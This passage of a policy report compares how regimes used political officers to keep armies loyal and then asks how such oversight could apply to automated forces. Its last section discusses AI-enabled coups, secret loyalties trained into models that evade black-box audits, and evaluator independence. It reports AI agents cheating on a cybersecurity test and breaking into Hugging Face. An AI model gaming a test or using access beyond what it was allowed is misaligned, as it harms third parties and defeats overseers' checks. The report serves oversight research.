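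The evidence of threats is weaker. IranWire's *IRGC Threatened Some "Experts" to Secure Mojtaba Khamenei's Leadership* (2026) reports that the Guards' Intelligence Organization threatened several dissenting members and their families, but it relies on one unnamed source. A former official told Hafezi and McDowall that the Guards had threatened critics. The Institute for the Study of War repeats the claim about families, citing Fassihi's newspaper and IranWire, but Fassihi describes no threats. The threats are plausible, given how the Guards treated Ayatollah Montazeri in 1997, but unproven.

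It is also unproven that the pressure changed the result. Many members wanted a defiant leader after the bombing, and Fassihi's sources say that anger at Trump and Netanyahu hurt the moderates. Outsiders had influenced the previous succession too. In 1989 the politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told the Assembly that the dying Khomeini had whispered Ali Khamenei's name to him. But Rafsanjani relied on a story about Khomeini's wishes, whereas the generals of 2026 may have overridden Ali Khamenei's. If the will is genuine, they went against his instructions but were loyal to the office of Supreme Leader and to their own idea of who should hold it.

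### The appointments of August 2026

The Guards pledged full obedience to Mojtaba as soon as he took office, according to Bloomberg's *Khamenei's Son Takes Power in Iran as Trump Downplays Oil Spike* (2026). In *A New Era and New Leadership*, Fassihi (2026) concluded from 23 interviews that a group of Guards commanders and their allies was making the main decisions on war and diplomacy. Abdolreza Davari, a politician who knows Mojtaba, compared him to the director of a board when speaking to Fassihi in April, and said, "The generals are the board members." Ynet reported that Mojtaba did not attend his father's funeral and had still not appeared in public by then.

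On 10 August his office published six military appointments. The table combines details from JNS and the Institute for the Study of War.

| Post | Appointee | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff, armed forces | Ali Abdollahi | Guards; also kept command of the wartime headquarters |
| Deputy chief of staff | Kioumars Heydari | Artesh; former commander of its ground forces |
| Commander of the Guards | Ahmad Vahidi | Had led them since March |
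| Deputy commander of the Guards | Mostafa Izadi | Ran a headquarters for cyber threats |
| Commander of the Guards' navy | Ali Ozamaei | Acting commander after an Israeli strike killed his predecessor in March |
| Head of the Basij | Hossein Taeb | Led it in 2009; replaced a chief whom Israel killed in March |

The Jerusalem Post points out that Vahidi and Ozamaei had already been doing these jobs without any published appointment from the Leader's office. Choosing the Guards' commander is one of the Leader's most important powers, so it matters who chose Vahidi in March. If the generals did, Mojtaba merely confirmed their decision five months later. The lack of a published appointment may also be innocent, because Israel was killing Iranian commanders and the Leader's office had good reason not to publish their names.

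The Institute for the Study of War sees the appointments as rewards, since Vahidi and Taeb had campaigned for Mojtaba. Taeb had also served in the same battalion as Mojtaba during the war with Iraq. Taeb was instructed to build a "popular intelligence network", which state media took to mean that the Basij would watch the population more closely. Mojtaba may have wanted a friend in charge of the Basij as a check on Vahidi, though Vahidi is formally Taeb's superior.

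Taeb is a cleric, but he commands the Basij rather than supervising its commander, so his appointment does not strengthen clerical oversight. The clerics who do supervise commanders have received much less attention. In December 2025, Abdollah Haji-Sadeghi was the Leader's representative in the Guards, the post that runs the IPO. CNA's *Iran supreme leader appoints former Guards chief as military adviser* reports that on 16 March Mojtaba told officials and heads of state institutions appointed by his father to "continue to carry on with their work". This presumably covered Haji-Sadeghi and the clerics below him, but it is unclear who still held these posts by August. None of the six August appointments was to a post in the IPO or OPI.

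Neither Fassihi's account of the succession nor Hafezi and McDowall's mentions the representative, the IPO or the OPI. They may have worked in secret, but they were weak at the time because they answer to the Supreme Leader, and there was none. If a Guards battalion had occupied a road bridge outside Tehran on 2 March, its cleric could have turned for help only to an interim council whose announcements the Guards were about to ignore.

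### Who saw it coming?

In February 2024 Abdi predicted that the Guards would play a more decisive role in the next succession, because the new Leader would take over in more turbulent times than Ali Khamenei had in 1989. She thought their role would matter even more if the succession coincided with protests or a foreign conflict. The succession came about seven weeks after mass protests and during a war. She also listed Mojtaba as a possible successor and thought any successor would need the Guards more than they needed him. Fassihi's reporting supports her on both points.

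Abdi deserves credit for explaining why this would happen, but Zimmt had already written in 2021 that the Guards were unlikely to take over while Ali Khamenei ruled, and that his death could speed up the militarization of the state. Abdi also expected hundreds of the new Leader's clerical appointees to keep important posts but have less power relative to the Guards. Too little is known about the clerics in the armed forces to judge whether she was right about this.

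Golkar argued in 2019 that indoctrination makes obedience more stable than force does. If he is right, the Guards should have held together when the Leader died, and they did. But so would a force with no ideology whose members expected to lose their posts, businesses and perhaps their lives if the regime fell. The foreign attack also gave the Guards less reason to fight one another, as McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts.

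### A united force and a weaker master

One argument that the system worked is that no faction of the Guards is known to have attacked another, or the Artesh, after the Guards lost the Leader and many commanders in a single day. The generals also went to the Assembly of Experts for a vote and accepted a cleric as commander-in-chief, when they could have tried to rule openly. They have disagreed about policy without fighting over it. Ghalibaf, now speaker of parliament, has favoured talks with the United States, while Vahidi and Jafari have taken a harder line. Keath and Rising (2026), in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran*, quote a description of "serious differences over the future path of the country".

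The oversight system arguably failed, because the overseers were supposed to keep the Guards dependent on the Leader, but the Guards' generals helped choose the new Leader. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Hafezi and McDowall that Mojtaba owed the Guards his position and so would not be "as supreme as his father was".

This second reading is more convincing about who had control, though the generals and the overseers were not really separate camps. Khademi had moved from the OPI to a job under the Guards' commander, and Mojtaba had dealt with the Guards on his father's behalf. These close ties probably helped the regime stay united in March 2026, but they also left few people with both the authority and the motive to resist the generals.

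Mojtaba has some freedom to act on his own. On 9 August he replaced Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, a Guards veteran, as his representative on the Supreme National Security Council, according to Rudaw. But he gave the post to another Guards veteran, Mohsen Rezaei, and kept Zolghadr as an adviser. Dismissing Vahidi against the other generals' wishes would be a much better test of his authority. His father did something similar when he dismissed Taeb in 2022, and Mojtaba has since put Taeb back in charge of the Basij.

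## Which designs kept armies loyal?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped crush the protests of January 2026, held together when the Supreme Leader died in February, and then lobbied for the man who would command them. Whether that counts as loyalty depends on what the word means. An army can be loyal by not trying to seize power, by using force against crowds when the ruler orders it, or by leaving political decisions to someone outside it, such as a party or a cleric. A ruler wants all three but may get only one or two.

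### Nine crises

| Crisis | Threat to the regime | Controls in place | What the forces did | Loyalty tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Sixth Corps, about 1995 | Famine; alleged plot in one corps | Separate reports from commanders, political officers and security officers | Officers of one corps faced charges; no other corps is known to have followed it | No coup | Good on the corps's dissolution; poor on the plot |
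| North Korea, purges since 2012 | New ruler dismissing his father's generals | The same, with party inspections | No visible resistance | Subordination | Good on dismissals; poor on private opinions |
| Vietnam, 1987–91 | Deep army cuts; loss of the Soviet patron | Party committees; political deputies | Accepted the cuts | No coup; subordination | Good on the cuts; thin on officers' discontent |
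| Cuba, Ochoa affair, 1989 | Popular general about to command the capital's troops | Party cells; counterintelligence | No known resistance to his execution | No coup | Good on events; weak on motives |
| Cuba, protests of 1994 and 2021 | Crowds in the streets | The same, plus army control of the Interior Ministry | Police, special troops and civilians did most of the work | Repression, barely | Good; the regular army did not have to fire |
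| Cuba, 2026 | Sanctions, an oil blockade and American appeals to officers | The same, plus army businesses | No serving general publicly broke with the government | No coup | Good on public conduct only |
| Iran, Nojeh plot, 1980 | Coup plot | Purges and informers; the Guards as a counterweight | At least 700 serving or retired servicemen and police joined; the Guards stopped them | No coup | Detailed interviews with plotters; disputed on who gave the warning |
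| Iran, protests, 1999 to January 2026 | Students, later much larger crowds | Clerics; counterintelligence | Guards and Basij crushed the protests | Repression | Good on the outcome; nothing on individual refusals |
| Iran, succession of 2026 | Leader killed in wartime | The same overseers, with no Leader to report to | Fought on, lobbied for Mojtaba Khamenei, rebuffed the interim president | No coup; subordination | Two sets of mostly anonymous interviews |

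No army overthrew any of these governments, so we can't judge from the absence of coups which design is best. Party cells in Cuba's army could not discuss an order, while a North Korean commissar can probably block one, and both regimes are still in power.

The systems differ more in how far they keep soldiers out of political decisions. In North Korea, party officials with no troops of their own control the generals' careers, and the generals have not been able to protect one another. In Cuba, serving officers made up the whole commission that supervised the party's work in the army. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards train and pay many of the clerics who watch them. Cuba's officers and the Guards have both had a large say in politics, which suggests that a force gains political influence when it employs its own overseers. But a force's existing strength may also determine who oversees it.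 Cuba's army was older than its party and was strong enough from the start to supply its own supervisors.

An army can be loyal in one sense and disloyal in another. The Guards commanders who threatened President Khatami in 1999 defied an elected civilian but served the Supreme Leader. Golkar gives examples from the Arab uprisings of 2011. Tunisia's army stopped supporting the dictator. Egypt's army helped to bring down Hosni Mubarak and later staged a coup against his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. Syria's army mostly stayed with Bashar al-Assad and helped him kill hundreds of thousands of people. Vietnam's army has attempted no known coup, but whether it would fire on a crowd is unproven.

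### Finding a plot and defeating a coup

Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, compared a sample of dictatorships with and without political officers between 1950 and 2010. He found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts, but not that they help defeat an attempt once it has begun.

His explanation is that political officers are scattered across the army and report upwards. An officer who lives in the barracks may notice that the battalion commander has started holding meetings without him. If he misses the signs, he has no troops of his own to stop a coup.

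Counterbalancing has nearly the opposite strengths. De Bruin combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that rival forces make coups fail mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. But in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she adds that regular soldiers may resent the rival force enough to attempt a new coup. A reviewer of the book, writing on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is also "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

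A calculation with invented figures shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose that officers form ten plots over several decades and that half of the coups they launch succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* puts the real success rate at nearly half. Without any controls, the ruler or his successors would lose power five times. If political officers stop six of the plots, four attempts remain and two succeed. A rival force that cuts the success rate to 30 per cent leaves three successful coups, or an expected 3.9 if it also provokes three more plots. Political officers do better in this example, but they would do worse if they caught only two plots, because four coups would then succeed.

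The cases in the table offer little support for Matthews's account of detection. There is no good evidence in any of them that a political officer uncovered a coup plot. According to accounts of the Nojeh plot and the Sixth Corps affair, others made the discovery. Political officers may have stopped other plots so early and quietly that outsiders never heard of them. They may also deter officers from plotting at all. But an army with no wish to rebel would also make few attempts, so it is hard to tell from a count of attempts what the political officers did.

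Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data from the Middle East and North Africa, argue that the best way to prevent coups depends on whether the threat comes from elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities. A political officer in a battalion may be well placed to detect a plot by its commander, but he is much less useful against a defence minister, who can use genuine orders to deploy the same battalion in a coup.

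### Safe each year, at risk over a lifetime

The best-known study of coup-proofing, by Quinlivan, examined three regimes that had survived, in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and treated their survival as the essential demonstration that coup-proofing works. But if a researcher studies only survivors, anything they have in common can look like the reason they survived. Similarly, the regimes in North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran have all survived and all have political officers, but this doesn't show that political officers kept their armies loyal.

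Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad then took power in a coup of his own and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. This change within one country is more persuasive evidence than the survival of three regimes, although Assad changed a great deal besides his methods of control.

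Albrecht is more skeptical in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015), which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. He agrees that coups became less common and that sophisticated coup-proofing buys rulers time, but finds that even long-serving rulers still face a high risk of a coup.

These findings are compatible, because coup-proofing can lower a ruler's risk of a coup in any given year while keeping him in power for more years, each of which carries some risk. A ruler who faces a 10 per cent risk each year for five years has about a 41 per cent chance of losing power to a coup. If coup-proofing cuts the risk to 2 per cent a year and he rules for 26 years, the chance is still about 41 per cent.

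Quinlivan's arithmetic also helps explain why a ruler with a large army might want political officers. Many Arab rulers relied on relatives and members of their own sect, but there were too few of them to fill a large army. Saddam Hussein's tribe had about 22,000 people, roughly 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population of some 22 million. To supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, about enough for the lower ranks of one division, a community would need more than 70,000 people even if every man of that age served. A party or a clerical network can recruit from the whole population, but it has to find out whether its recruits are loyal.

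### The price in battle

Quinlivan thought that Iraq and Syria had politicised their armed forces so heavily that they could not use their full military strength. Caitlin Talmadge examines this problem in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. She argues that armies fight worse when rulers promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralise command and stop officers from sharing information.

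Her cases also show that political officers need not ruin an army. North Vietnam had commissars and party committees and still fought far better than South Vietnam. In Iran, the purges probably did more damage than the clerics, at least in the first weeks of the war with Iraq, because dismissing trained pilots hurts an air force more than making them attend clerics' lectures.

Two of Quinlivan's three survivors have since fallen, neither to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003. By 2019, when Golkar wrote, Syria's army seemed a model of loyalty to a dictator. In late 2024 rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Hafez's son, in less than two weeks. His army never turned on him, but much of it abandoned its positions rather than fight for him.

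### What else could explain it?

The regimes in North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran all came out of revolution or war. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way et al., 2020) argues that such origins explain much of their endurance. Revolutionary regimes typically face extreme military threats early on. The paper argues that these threats produce a cohesive ruling party and loyal security forces, and lead the regime to destroy rival centres of power. It finds that revolutionary regimes typically last more than fifty years, even with poor economies and disastrous policies. If this is right, political officers may be a by-product of the same history that made the army loyal.

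The political scientist Dan Slater offers a simpler explanation in *The Origins of Military Supremacy in Dictatorships*. He argues that parties usually control armies they built from scratch and struggle to control armies with separate origins. Iran fits this pattern well. The regime inherited the Artesh, which produced a serious coup plot within eighteen months. It created the Guards itself, and no comparable plot among them is known. The Artesh plot came before Khamenei built up the present system of clerics and counterintelligence, so it is better evidence of how an army's origins affect its loyalty than of how well that system works.

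Foreign patrons sometimes impose controls on rulers who might not have chosen them, which provides another way to test the designs. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) studied all the dictatorships that depended on a great power between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Casey attributes this to the coup-prevention methods Moscow imposed on its clients. In *Up in Arms*, he argues that Washington encouraged its clients to build strong, independent armies, which often later staged coups.

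This is some of the best evidence for Soviet-style controls, though Moscow also chose which regimes to sponsor. It exported the controls as a package, so we can't tell how much of their success was due to the political officers and how much to the secret police.

In Mozambique, the possible causes of army loyalty are hard to separate. FRELIMO, a guerrilla movement that won independence from Portugal in 1975, survived a coup attempt that year and put political officers in its army in 1978. Matthews points out that the country then had no coup attempt for more than forty years, despite a terrible civil war. This supports his argument about political officers. But FRELIMO also came out of an armed revolution, built its own army and had close ties to Moscow, so the case could also support the arguments of Lachapelle and colleagues, Slater and Casey.

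The failed coup of 1975 also makes it hard to tell whether the controls kept the army loyal. Rulers often tighten their controls after a coup attempt, when they may also be arresting or dismissing the officers most likely to try again. If the army is quiet afterwards, that could be because of the new controls or because the plotters are gone. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing. It starts from the puzzle of how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, and builds on arguments that timing is essential.

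Purges cause the same problem in Iran. According to Golkar, after Khamenei became Supreme Leader in 1989, his representative in the Guards had the task of removing members who were not loyal enough to Khamenei, including supporters of Ayatollah Montazeri.

Loyalty may also have depended on several measures rather than one. In a study of Turkey, Ülgül and Demir conclude that a country with politically ambitious officers will struggle to control them unless it uses several kinds of coup-proofing at once. Iran likewise needed both an informer and the Guards to stop the Nojeh plot.

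### Regimes that fell anyway

Several communist or Soviet-backed governments that had political officers still lost power. In Ethiopia, Mengistu Haile Mariam's army had commissars, but senior generals tried to overthrow him in May 1989 while he was visiting East Germany. The coup failed, and rebels took the capital two years later. Afghanistan's communist government also had political officers. Its defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, attempted a coup in March 1990, and the government collapsed in 1992 after Soviet aid ended.

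Both governments had taken over armies they had not built, which fits Slater's argument. Casey could reply that both coups failed and that both governments fell after losing much or all of their Soviet support.

The Romanian army obeyed Nicolae Ceaușescu for decades. In December 1989 soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara and Bucharest, then changed sides within days. A study that counted only coup attempts would have rated the army loyal almost until the day Ceaușescu fled.

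The Soviet Union fits worst with the view that political officers or revolutionary origins keep armies loyal. The Communist Party had created the Red Army and kept political officers in it for most of its history. Yet the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, helped lead the coup attempt of August 1991. Political officers could do little about a plot led by such senior officials. The attempt failed within three days, partly because some commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

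### How many overseers are enough?

The Soviet coup of 1991 shows why adding overseers may not make a ruler much safer. Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as including several security agencies that watch the army and one another, each with an independent line of communication to the leader. Their independence matters at least as much as their number.

Suppose a ruler has three chains of informers in his army, each with a 50 per cent chance of reporting a plot. If the chains are independent, the chance that all three fail to report it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one reports it is 87.5 per cent.

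If there is a 30 per cent chance that the plotters have compromised all the chains together, for instance because everyone shares the profits from smuggling, the chains can catch the plot only in the other 70 per cent of cases. The ruler's chance of hearing about it then falls to 0.7 × 0.875, or about 61 per cent. With *n* chains it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which stays below 70 per cent however many chains he adds.

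| Number of chains | Fully independent | 10% chance of joint compromise | 30% chance of joint compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 78.8% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 84.4% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 69.9% |

Two chains with a 10 per cent risk of being compromised together are better than four with a 30 per cent risk. A ruler in this position should worry more about whether his informers share funding, friends or a boss than about hiring more of them.

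Overseers can lose their independence in many ways. Pak Hui Chol's network sold posts in both North Korea's political bureau and its defence ministry. In Cuba, generals from the army took charge of the Interior Ministry, which might have had to watch that army. Even a sensible personnel policy can make overseers less independent. Lim cites a 2021 analysis which found that five of the Chinese air force's past political commissars had previously held senior commands, and that three later became the air force's commanders. Their command experience probably helped them understand air operations, but they also had reasons to stay on good terms with the commanders they were supposed to watch.

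More chains also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent chains wrongly accuses 5 per cent of innocent commanders in a year, about 14 per cent of innocent commanders will face at least one false accusation. Such mistakes can be damaging, as Iran found when Iraq invaded soon after the arrests at Ahvaz.

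## Which features could be used to oversee automated forces?

The overseers in North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran watched people, because a general who wanted to seize power needed soldiers to drive trucks, guard checkpoints and keep quiet, and any of them might refuse or talk. If drones and software replace those soldiers, he needs far fewer people's consent. Some features of these systems could still help, especially a reporting line outside the commander's control and a second approval for software changes. But the systems served rulers, so these features would protect the public only if someone other than the ruler appointed the overseers.

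### Fewer people to persuade

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then trust with power. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next model.

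According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), soldiers can check a government by refusing particular orders, and by overthrowing it or letting others do so if it antagonises them too much. Automation weakens both checks and creates new ways to capture an army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists hidden instructions from insiders, cyberattacks, and leaders who use the machines to stay in office.

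Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of the 500 soldiers in a battalion has a 1 per cent chance of warning someone about a suspicious order. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody gives a warning is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent. If five technicians run a battalion of machines instead, and each is as likely to give a warning as a soldier, the chance that nobody does is about 95 per cent. The real gap would be smaller, because soldiers don't decide independently and one lie from their colonel can fool them all.

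A commenter on the LessWrong page of Davidson and colleagues' report points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with other aims could then take power itself. Rulers have long faced the same dilemma with their guards. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would do little to reassure the public.

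Automated forces are still mostly in the future. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but drone units still need pilots, mechanics and drivers, all of whom can refuse orders.

### Human judgment over weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)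 notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons.

The rule deals with machines that act without enough human control, but does much less to prevent a human from misusing them. A defence minister who sent 500 armed robots to seize a road bridge outside his own capital would be breaking other laws, but he would still be exercising human judgment over the robots.

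President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. There is no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It names no outside body to judge whether an order is lawful before machines carry it out.

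US military planners expect less human involvement in targeting. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

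On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to establish by October 2027. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that officials have since set dates for the next steps. Senate confirmation resembles the power of North Korea's Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) over senior appointments, except that an elected body holds it. But confirmation happens only once, before the commander starts the job.

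Congress could add further checks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers one attempt, though the panel's approval alone doesn't make the rules law.

### Six features compared

This table's comparisons with political officers are inferences. The last column shows whether each technical measure is a published proposal, an existing practice or also an inference.

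| Feature | What the human version relied on | What a technical version would need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | Officers who lived with the unit and reported outside its command | Automatic records of orders, sent to a body the commander doesn't control | Inference |
| Consent before certain orders | A commissar's signature or a committee's vote | A second key, held outside the chain of command | Inference, building on a published limit on one person's control |
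| Approval before promotion | Party scores, or clerical and security clearance | Outside tests and a second signature before deployment or update | Partly existing practice |
| Outside inspection of the overseers | A party department or the ruler's own commission | Checks on evaluators' funding, access and other business | Partly published |
| Rotation | Short terms in office | Fixed terms for evaluators and key holders | Inference |
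| Rival forces | Separate armies with separate commanders | Systems from independent developers, under separate commanders | Several suppliers: published; separate commanders: inference |

### Records and second keys

A political officer may learn of a plot because he lives beside the plotters. The nearest technical equivalent is a record of every order and software change, which the machines send automatically to an outside body. Automatic reporting avoids the risk of an officer taking a share of smuggling profits. But the record wouldn't show that a commander had started holding meetings without his deputy, and it might contain nothing suspicious until the plotters gave their order, so somebody would still have to watch the few people who control the machines.

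Commissars and party committees slow many ordinary decisions. A technical system could require consent more selectively, for example before armed machines enter the capital. Davidson and colleagues propose a related limit, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Requiring someone else's consent would be one way to enforce this limit, as long as the commander could not reinstall the software without that requirement.

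A rule that requires two people to act together can guard against a rogue subordinate without restraining the leader. American nuclear crews work in pairs so that no crew member can use a weapon alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

### Approval before an update

A major in Iran's Revolutionary Guards needs clearance from clerics and counterintelligence before he can be promoted. Automated forces could require similar clearance before their software is deployed and before each later update. Approval matters even more for machines because a single update could change every drone in a fleet overnight, while a promotion changes only one officer's job.

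The Pentagon already has part of such a procedure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance in force since 8 September 2026. People must review and approve any change an AI makes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and main datasets they used. MeriTalk mentions no requirement for a reviewer from outside the department. The guidance therefore protects better against bad code than against a disloyal official who outranks the reviewers.

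Any approval step will also come under pressure from people who need weapons quickly. In a September memo on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay and required a signed explanation for every refusal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time if the first review was honest, but a second team might be the only one to find out if someone corrupted it.

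### Who inspects the evaluators?

North Korea's General Political Bureau once went 21 years without a full outside inspection. Some AI developers have promised to give outsiders continuous access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Executives of six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

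The arrangements differ in how independent the evaluators are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, will have six people at Anthropic with access similar to that of the company's own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but can ask it to redact information in a few agreed categories. The consulting firm Accenture is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The clerics on the payroll of Iran's Guards illustrate this concern.

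Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say.

Even a well-informed evaluator can miss a lot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. The reported agreements cover the developers' models and safety practices but not what an army does with a model after buying it, so military inspectors would need similar access to classified systems.

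Fixed terms would make it harder for evaluators to build a network like Pak Hui Chol's in North Korea, but new evaluators would know less about the systems. Replacing a model with the same developer's next version would not guard against such networks, because the same people may have trained both.

### Rival systems

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI systems from several providers. Trump's memorandum also calls for multiple vendors, partly to avoid dependence on one company. The Pentagon wants regional commanders to choose their own mix of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. But drones from different vendors do not counterbalance each other if they are all in the same general's chain of command.

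Systems from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even if they came from different companies. This is a good reason not to assume that two suppliers provide two independent checks. However, the researchers did not test weapons, and newer models may differ, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often two fleets of drones would fail together.

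Agents that one company runs are even less likely to be independent of each other, because they may be copies of the same model. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide. An army that used one such agent to check another could not assume that the checking agent would object.

### Fear, money and refusal

The old systems relied largely on fear and ambition. An AI system has no relatives for the secret police to threaten, and it can't be rewarded with a job after retirement, such as managing a hotel. But threats and rewards still work on the engineers, commanders and evaluators around it. A dictator could therefore put political officers over his programmers, which would be cheaper than putting them in every company of a large army.

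A soldier's refusal to fire, like that of the Romanian soldiers who changed sides in 1989, is harder to replace. Designers can build a limit into a weapon, such as a block on firing at crowds, but anyone with enough access to the software can remove it, perhaps from the whole force at once. An officer who wants thousands of reluctant soldiers to fire has to persuade or frighten them.

Refusal was never a dependable safeguard, as the thousands of deaths in Iran in January 2026 show. AI systems also sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody could rely on such a malfunction to stop a massacre.

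### Training as indoctrination

Political instruction may never have changed many soldiers' beliefs. Training could be much more effective on machines, because it alters a model's behaviour directly and the people in charge can repeat it until the model passes their tests. NSPM-11 calls for "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. The memorandum also requires AI systems to comply with the law. But a usurper who gains control of the training may be able to steer a system as easily as its lawful commanders could.

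A hidden loyalty may also be hard to find afterwards. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained secret loyalties into models of three sizes. Auditors who could examine only the models' responses rarely detected the loyalties. They did better when they knew whom the loyalty favoured, but still missed most cases. Monitoring the training data worked much better. Loyalties planted for an experiment may differ from real ones, but the results suggest that overseers need to see the training data as well as the finished model.

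Teaching is therefore the most dangerous power to copy from political officers. Control over the teachers, which Iran's Supreme Leader has in the Revolutionary Guards, is more useful to copy. A democracy could require several institutions to approve a military model's training data and objectives. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. That would be a better aim than obedience to a person. But lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, and a machine might have to act before a court could decide.

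### Whom would it protect?

The main objection to borrowing these features is that political officers kept the army loyal to the ruler and gave the public no protection against him. A dictator could keep all the second keys himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one who suppresses uprisings with drones and robots "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". He would be safer than Kim Jong Un, who still relies on people to watch his generals and has to worry about their loyalty.

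The objection is right about the record, but it applies more to the people who controlled the overseers than to the methods. The clerics in the Guards report to the Supreme Leader because he appoints them. If a legislature appointed the people who received the reports and held the keys, the same methods could restrain a president. But the formal power to appoint them would not be enough. Vietnam's constitution lets the state president choose the head of the army's political department, but the party controls both men's careers.

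AI companies could try to provide a check by refusing to let a government use their models for repression. But Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets it as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit government use. There is a good reason to deny companies the power to disable military systems, since their executives could use it for their own ends, but a public institution would then have to provide the check.

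### An inspectorate with a second key

This design is an inference from the record, not a published proposal. A legislature would create an inspectorate for automated forces and elect its head by a two-thirds vote for a single seven-year term. Only a court could dismiss the head. The legislature would approve the inspectorate's budget separately from the defence budget, and inspectors could not work for the armed forces or their suppliers for five years after leaving.

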